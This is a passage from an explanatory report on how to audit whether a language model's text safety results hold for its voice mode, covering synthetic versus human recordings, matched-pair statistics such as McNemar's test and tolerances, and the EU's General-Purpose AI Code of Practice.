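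To measure the effect of the human voices, the team transcribed 385 of the conversations with Whisper and had a TTS system read the transcripts. Models that replied in text passed more often with the synthetic version, by an average of 7.5 percent in relative terms, or about 2 percentage points (eight conversations). GPT Realtime gained most, rising from 24.2 to 29.4 percent. Models that replied in speech did 2.5 percent worse with synthetic voices, and the researchers suggest that their training may favour real speech. But the decline amounts to only one to three conversations per model, too few to need an explanation.

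The small average difference doesn't show that synthetic tests are nearly as good as tests with real recordings. Both versions use sentences that people made up as they spoke, so the comparison changes the voice but mostly keeps the untidy phrasing. A text test read aloud by a synthetic voice lacks both the real voice and the untidy phrasing. Gosai and colleagues say that in their internal tests, synthetic speech raised scores even more for scripted dialogue.

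Human recordings don't rule out text shortcuts either. The team gave GPT-5 transcripts of the 67 conversations that involve interruptions or depend on something audible, such as rain or the speaker's mood. GPT-5 passed 35.8 percent of them, more than GPT Realtime did from the recordings (19.4 percent), presumably because the surrounding words gave away some of the cues. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, however, did better from the recordings (49.3 percent) than from transcripts (34.3 percent).

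The test also does not measure how replies sound, because the judge reads only the text that a model generates with its speech. Gosai and colleagues call this a key limitation.

### Which questions need recordings of people

Synthetic speech works best for controlled comparisons. A tester can hold the words and voice fixed and change only the emotion or the noise, which few human speakers could do reliably. It also suits repeated checks after each update and matched pairs that test whether a model treats the same words alike. It can find possible failures cheaply, but some will be false alarms, so a tester should confirm the important ones with a human recording.

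Recordings of people are needed to test whether a model understands children, natural accents or someone who changes their mind mid-sentence, and to measure how often it fails with its actual callers. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, recommends a similar division of work. Developers start with synthetic requests as a baseline, then test similar tasks with saved recordings, for which human speech is "strongly preferred", and finally run whole simulated conversations. The guide also recommends checking both what an agent says and what it does.

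A larger synthetic test can't make up for a lack of human recordings. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share $p$ of real callers, and synthetic speech shifts the measured rate by $b$. More synthetic clips reduce random error but leave $b$ unchanged. A random sample of $n$ real recordings has a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which equals $b$ when

$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

If $p$ is 10 percent and $b$ is 3 percentage points, $n$ is 100. Even a million synthetic clips would then give an estimate of the rate no more accurate than one from 100 recordings of real callers. The tester also needs some real recordings to find out how large $b$ is.

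## Designing an audit that checks whether text results carry over

The developer in the opening example has a good text safety report and a voice mode due next month. An auditor can treat the report as a list of claims and check which ones hold for speech. One claim might be that the model gives harmful answers to about 3 percent of dangerous requests. The work needed to check each claim depends on the product's design and on whether a voice could change the model's answer.

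### What the language model receives

The developer can tell the auditor whether the product is a cascade or a speech LLM, whether the language model still has the weights that passed the text test, and which instructions, tools and filters surround it. These surroundings can affect safety results even if the weights are the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six text models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds (software that organises calls to a model). One scaffold split each question among several calls, most of which no longer included the multiple-choice options. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. On one set of questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A voice mode with its own hidden instructions, such as "answer in two short sentences", is also a new configuration.

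Many of a cascade's text results can carry over to speech if the rest of the setup is the same. The auditor plays recordings of the test prompts to the product's own recogniser and compares the transcripts with the typed prompts. If 80 of 1,000 transcripts differ, the auditor needs to rerun only those 80, because the language model would receive the other 920 exactly as before. A speech LLM processes the audio without this transcript step, so the auditor has to rerun all 1,000 prompts as speech.

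An auditor with only the public interface may have to infer the design. If the product can reliably tell a child's voice from an adult's when both say the same words, the model receives more than a plain transcript. If it can't, that proves nothing, since speech LLMs often ignore such cues. Where the language model's weights are public, the auditor can also build a cascade around it and compare the two systems' answers one by one, as Billa did. Billa scored the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

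$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the systems agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. When judging whether a text is positive or negative, Ultravox had an agreement score of 0.75 with its cascade and Qwen2-Audio had 0.54 with its own, so text results for the language model are better evidence about Ultravox than about Qwen2-Audio. These scores are for quiet conditions. With background chatter as loud as the speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points better than a strong cascade on this task to 5.6 points worse.

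### Sorting the claims

*VoxSafeBench* separates risks in the words from risks in the voice or the scene, and an auditor can sort a text report's claims in a similar way.

| Claim in the text report | Should the voice change the answer? | Tests in speech |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines requests for weapon instructions | No | Matched pairs, in several voices |
| It assesses equally qualified candidates equally | No | Matched pairs, then the same answers in different accents |
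| It gives suitable answers to users who say they are children | Yes, if a child doesn't mention their age | Matched pairs with the age stated, then child and adult voices without it |
| It keeps one user's secrets from another | Yes, if two people share a device | Matched pairs, then the same request from each person |

The voice may make a difference even where it shouldn't, so a single neutral voice isn't enough for the first two rows. Some properties of a voice mode, such as whether it starts speaking in the user's voice, have no text result to carry over, so they need their own tests.

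### Running the matched pairs

The auditor draws prompts at random from the text test, adds extra prompts on the most serious topics if the budget allows, and reports those topics separately. Choosing prompts that the model is known to have failed in text would bias the comparison, because the speech results could then only match or beat the text results. *Multimodal Large Language Model Evaluation with Understanding of Modality Gap* (2025), a technical disclosure about voice agents, proposes removing scoring criteria that make no sense in audio, then running the text and audio versions in parallel. The auditor has to remove those criteria from both scores.

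A model may answer the same typed prompt differently on two occasions, so some disagreements between text and speech results have nothing to do with speech. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this variation with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. It draws on an earlier method that also used positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. In a voice audit, the null test is to run the typed prompts twice and compare the answers. A suitable positive control is a version of the model with deliberately weakened refusals, which the audit should detect.

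Repeating each prompt reduces random variation. In an example by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because that changes the behaviour under test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, on 164 coding problems, averaging repeated answers cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2. (The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random error.)

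If a request gets a harmful answer in one voice, it probably will in others, so 1,000 prompts recorded in five voices are not 5,000 independent tests. Miller measured a similar effect on a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treats all 2,500 items as independent. The simplest remedy is to average the results for each prompt and analyse the 1,000 averages.

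The scoring method can itself create a gap between text and speech results. If a judge model wrongly labels 1 percent of safe written replies as harmful, but 3 percent of safe spoken ones because of transcription errors, speech will look about 2 points worse even if the model is equally safe in both forms. An audit should therefore have people check a sample of labels from each form. In Gringras's study, scoring replies by keywords instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

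### A hypothetical audit of 1,000 prompts

Suppose the auditor gives a speech LLM 1,000 harmful requests, each once as text and once as speech, and counts a harmful answer as a failure.

| | Fails in speech | Passes in speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in text | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Passes in text | 34 | 936 | 970 |
| Total | 52 | 948 | 1,000 |

The failure rate is 3.0 percent in text and 5.2 percent in speech, a behaviour gap of 2.2 percentage points. With $b=34$ failures only in speech, $c=12$ only in text and $n=1{,}000$ prompts, the standard error of the gap is

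$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}\approx 0.67\text{ points}$$

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 to 3.5 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the auditor had used different prompts for text and speech, the standard error would have been 0.89 points, and reducing it to 0.67 would have required about 1,700 prompts in each form.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between the 34 and the 12:

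$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{22^2}{46}\approx 10.5$$

If the model were equally likely to fail only in speech and only in text, this number would exceed 3.84 in about 5 percent of audits and 10.5 in about one in 800. The model therefore almost certainly fails more often in speech than in text.

The text and speech forms agree on 95.4 percent of the prompts, but nearly all of that agreement comes from prompts that fail in neither form. Cohen's kappa is only 0.42. Text testing missed 34 of the 52 speech failures, or 65 percent. A developer who fixed only the 30 text failures would leave those 34 in place.

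### Setting a tolerance

To decide whether a gap of 2.2 points matters, the auditor needs a tolerance, which is the largest gap that would still count as carrying over. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises declaring it before the experiment and then checking whether the whole 95 percent interval lies within it. Suppose the developer and auditor agreed on 2 points. The interval runs from 0.9 to 3.5, so the gap could be smaller or larger than the tolerance, and the audit hasn't shown whether the text result carries over.

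Failing to find a statistically significant difference between text and speech doesn't show that they are the same, though auditors often conclude that it does. Small audits are more likely to lead to this mistake because they are more likely to miss a real difference. The worked example appears below with three other invented audits.

| Prompts | Fail only in text | Fail only in speech | Gap and 95% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Within 2 points? |
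|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.0 (−3.9 to 3.9) | No | Not shown |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 (−1.3 to 7.3) | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 12 | 34 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | Yes | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 200 | 260 | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | Yes | Shown |

The second audit found a larger gap than the third, but it had too few prompts to rule out chance. With only five disagreements, an exact McNemar's test can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold, even if all five are failures in speech. The last audit found a real difference, but it is too small to matter under the agreed tolerance.

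Real evaluations also produce results like the one in the last row. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had detectable differences between the languages, but all were at most 4.8 points, within the tolerance of 10. Two of Gringras's scaffolds lowered average safety by a statistically significant 0.8 points, within a tolerance of 2. Safety changed much more for particular models and tests, so a voice audit needs a tolerance for each claim rather than one for the overall result.

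The right tolerance depends on the harm. Ten points may be fine for puzzles, but it would let a harmful-answer rate of 3 percent rise to 13. Even a 2-point tolerance would let that rate rise by two thirds, to 5 percent, which might be acceptable for mild profanity but not for weapon instructions. The auditor can also report the smallest tolerance the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for its equivalence tests, so that readers can apply stricter or looser standards. In the worked example, that tolerance is $2.2+1.645\times0.67\approx3.3$ points at the 5 percent level.

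The tolerance also determines how many prompts the audit needs. Let $\Delta$ be the tolerance, $\delta$ the true gap and $d$ the share of prompts on which the two forms disagree. For an 80 percent chance that the top of the interval falls below the tolerance, the auditor needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,d}{(\Delta-\delta)^2}$$

With disagreement on 4.6 percent of prompts and a tolerance of 2 points, the audit needs about 900 prompts if there is no true gap and 3,600 if the true gap is 1 point. With a tolerance of half a point and no true gap, it needs about 14,400.

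An auditor may see no failures on the most serious requests, but this is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it looks. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is about 5 percent when $p$ is 1 percent, so a failure rate of 1 in 100 could still produce this result. For equally strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

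### When text results save speech tests

Text tests are cheap, and the developer may already have thousands of results. Suppose there are 10,000 more, on prompts drawn at random from the same pool as the 1,000 matched ones, with the same failure rate of 3.0 percent. Treating them as speech results would give a precise answer that is 2.2 points too low. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small set of expensive measurements with a large set of cheap, possibly biased ones. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to people's ratings of translations and automatic scores. Here speech results take the place of the ratings and text results the place of the automatic scores:

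$$\hat p=\bar s+w\,(\bar t_{\text{extra}}-\bar t_{\text{matched}})$$

The estimate starts from $\bar s$, the failure rate in the 1,000 speech tests. It then adds a correction for any difference in difficulty between the matched prompts and the 10,000 extra ones, judged by their failure rates in text, $\bar t$. The weight $w$ scales the correction. In this example both text rates are 3.0 percent, so the correction is zero and the estimate is 5.2 percent at any weight. The weight affects only the estimate's precision.

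A weight of 1 means averaging the 10,000 extra text results and adding the gap from the matched pairs. The standard error is then 0.70 points, the same as for the 1,000 speech tests alone, so the extra results do not make the estimate more precise. This is because most speech failures have no counterpart in text, and at full weight the correction adds about as much noise as it removes.

The best weight is smaller. The formula from Gao and colleagues gives 0.51, or 0.56 if the auditor averages all 11,000 text results instead of just the extra ones. Either way, the standard error falls to 0.64 points, which is as precise as about 1,200 speech tests without any text. The 11,000 text tests therefore replace about 200 speech tests. They are worth running for this purpose only if a speech test costs more than 50 times as much as a text test, though existing text results are free.

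With plenty of text results, the share of speech tests saved is about the square of the correlation between text failures and speech failures. The correlation here is 0.43, which would give a saving of about 19 percent. The actual saving is 17 percent because there are only ten times as many extra text results as matched pairs. Because text and speech have different failure rates, the correlation would be only 0.75 even if every request that failed in text also failed in speech, and the saving would be 56 percent. If text and speech failures were uncorrelated, there would be no saving, and the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) would reduce to the ordinary ones. An auditor can't learn the correlation without running some matched pairs.

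Text results help much more with finding failures than with measuring their rate. Of the 30 requests that failed in text, 18 (60 percent) also failed in speech, compared with 3.5 percent of those that passed in text. A developer looking for spoken requests to fix should therefore start with the known text failures, as long as nobody uses those results to estimate how often the voice mode fails.

### Voice-only tests and retesting

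When the voice should change the answer, the auditor can record each prompt in two voices and use the same four-way table, with the two voices in place of text and speech. A prompt passes only if the model handles it correctly in both voices. The auditor can use the earlier checks to help explain failures, since they test whether the model recognises the voice and how it responds when the prompt states the age. Claims about a particular group of callers also need recordings of real people from that group.

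How much to repeat after an update depends on what changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New recogniser in a cascade | Transcribe the sample again and rerun prompts whose transcripts changed |
| New audio encoder or projector, same language model | The spoken half of the matched pairs and all voice-only tests |
| Fine-tuning of the language model | Both halves of the matched pairs and all voice-only tests |
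| New second model for delegated work | Text and speech tests of the tasks it handles |
| New instructions or filters | Every test of the modes that use them |

The auditor should repeat the audit most fully after fine-tuning, because training on even harmless spoken questions can weaken a model's refusals, and by different amounts than training on their transcripts. The auditor should also keep some prompts hidden from the developer for each round. A developer who has seen the whole test can fix the model's responses to those prompts without making it safer on others.

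### Auditors with and without access to the model

An auditor who can inspect the model can confirm that the voice mode uses the same weights that passed the text test, which outside testing cannot establish. Access also helps explain failures. For the 34 requests that failed only in speech, the auditor can check whether the words reached the language model, whether a probe detects harm, and whether the model's refusal signal was weak.

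The tools for this are still crude. Billa translated Ultravox's last-layer vectors at the audio positions back into words, and only 34 percent of the word fragments appeared in the true transcript. A separate copy of the language model, given this garbled text, sorted news stories almost exactly as Ultravox did ($\kappa=0.94$). When the two models judged sentiment, agreement fell to 0.14, perhaps because the decoding lost words such as "not". An auditor using a readout like this might see that a request was about explosives but not that the speaker asked how to avoid making them.

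Access can also make tests more precise. Miller suggests using the probability of each possible answer instead of one sampled answer, which removes two thirds of the variance in the example with evenly spread difficulty. This suits questions with one-word answers but not refusals, where it would measure only how the reply begins. These measurements cannot replace the matched pairs, because probes can detect harm that does not affect the model's reply, and nobody can directly observe the divergence in the KL bound.

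An auditor with only interface access can still run matched pairs, voice-only tests and repeats, which are the tests needed to determine whether a claim carries over. This level of access adds two obstacles. Some voice interfaces don't accept typed prompts, so on those the auditor can measure the failure rate in speech but not the behaviour gap. The developer may also update the model without notice, so the auditor should record the date and version of every run and regularly repeat a small fixed set of prompts to detect changes.

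### The European Union's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest thing to an official requirement in this area. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to running evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", so the commitment covers speech only where speech is relevant to that risk. The code lists the ability to process text, images, audio and video among possible sources of risk. It doesn't prescribe speech tests, matched pairs or a tolerance for the gap between text and speech.

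Other commitments resemble the procedure above. Developers have to test the model in a way that matches its expected use, including in systems they plan to build it into. They also have to show external validity, meaning that test results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. One suggested way to do this is to document how the test differs from real use. A developer with only text results for a voice product would therefore have to explain why those results are enough. Suggested signs of a sound evaluation include large samples and statistical power, and evaluators should get access to the model's internal vectors and raw output scores where appropriate.

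The code also lets a developer skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences, such as in architecture, that could foreseeably add material risk. Google makes a broadly similar argument when it relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro for its voice model. An audio encoder is a difference in architecture, and matched pairs could help determine whether it adds risk.

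The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and only systemic risks. It names four: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers also have to consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or fundamental rights. A voice mode that reads out account numbers or helps a child place a bet would fall outside the chapter unless the developer judged the risk to be systemic.

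The code is voluntary, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, and developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The signatories include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, through measures such as requesting information or recalling a model.
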